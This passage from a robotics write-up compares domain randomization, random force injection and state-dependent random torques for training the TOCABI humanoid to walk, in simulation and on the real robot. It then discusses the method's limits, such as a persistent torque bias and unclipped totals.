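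They tested the method on TOCABI, a 1.8 m humanoid weighing about 100 kg, whose harmonic drives have a gear ratio of 100. They compared it with domain randomization and with random force injection, which adds random offsets and noise that don't depend on the robot's state. Each policy had to walk at 0.4 m/s.

| Training method | Simulation with unexpected springs in the joints | Simulation with soft ground | Real robot |
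|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | All failed | All failed | Two of three walked |
| Random force injection | All walked | All failed | None walked |
| State-dependent torques | All walked | All walked | All walked |

The result is promising, but on the real robot the new method and ordinary randomization differed by only one failed training run, and different randomization ranges might have removed that difference. Random force injection did better than domain randomization in the test with springs but worse on the robot, so success against one artificial error is weak evidence of success on hardware.

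This experiment also combined methods, training every policy with random delays of up to 10 ms, a reward for imitating a reference walk, and the energy term of Fu and colleagues. It didn't include an actuator network or fitted motor parameters, so it can't show whether random torques could replace either.

Random torques should make exploitation harder when a trick depends on one precise motor response, because that response changes with every attempt. They help less when the simulated motor is always too strong. Suppose that at high speed the simulator gives a joint 20 Nm more than the real motor can deliver. With random torques of up to 50 Nm in either direction, the simulated joint gets between 30 Nm less and 70 Nm more than the real one. The policy sometimes trains with too little torque, but on average it still gets 20 Nm too much.

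The published formula adds the random torque after limiting the policy's own torque, so the total can exceed the joint's maximum. Clipping the total would prevent this. The random network also has no memory, so its output can't represent a motor that slowly heats up or a battery that runs down during a long walk.
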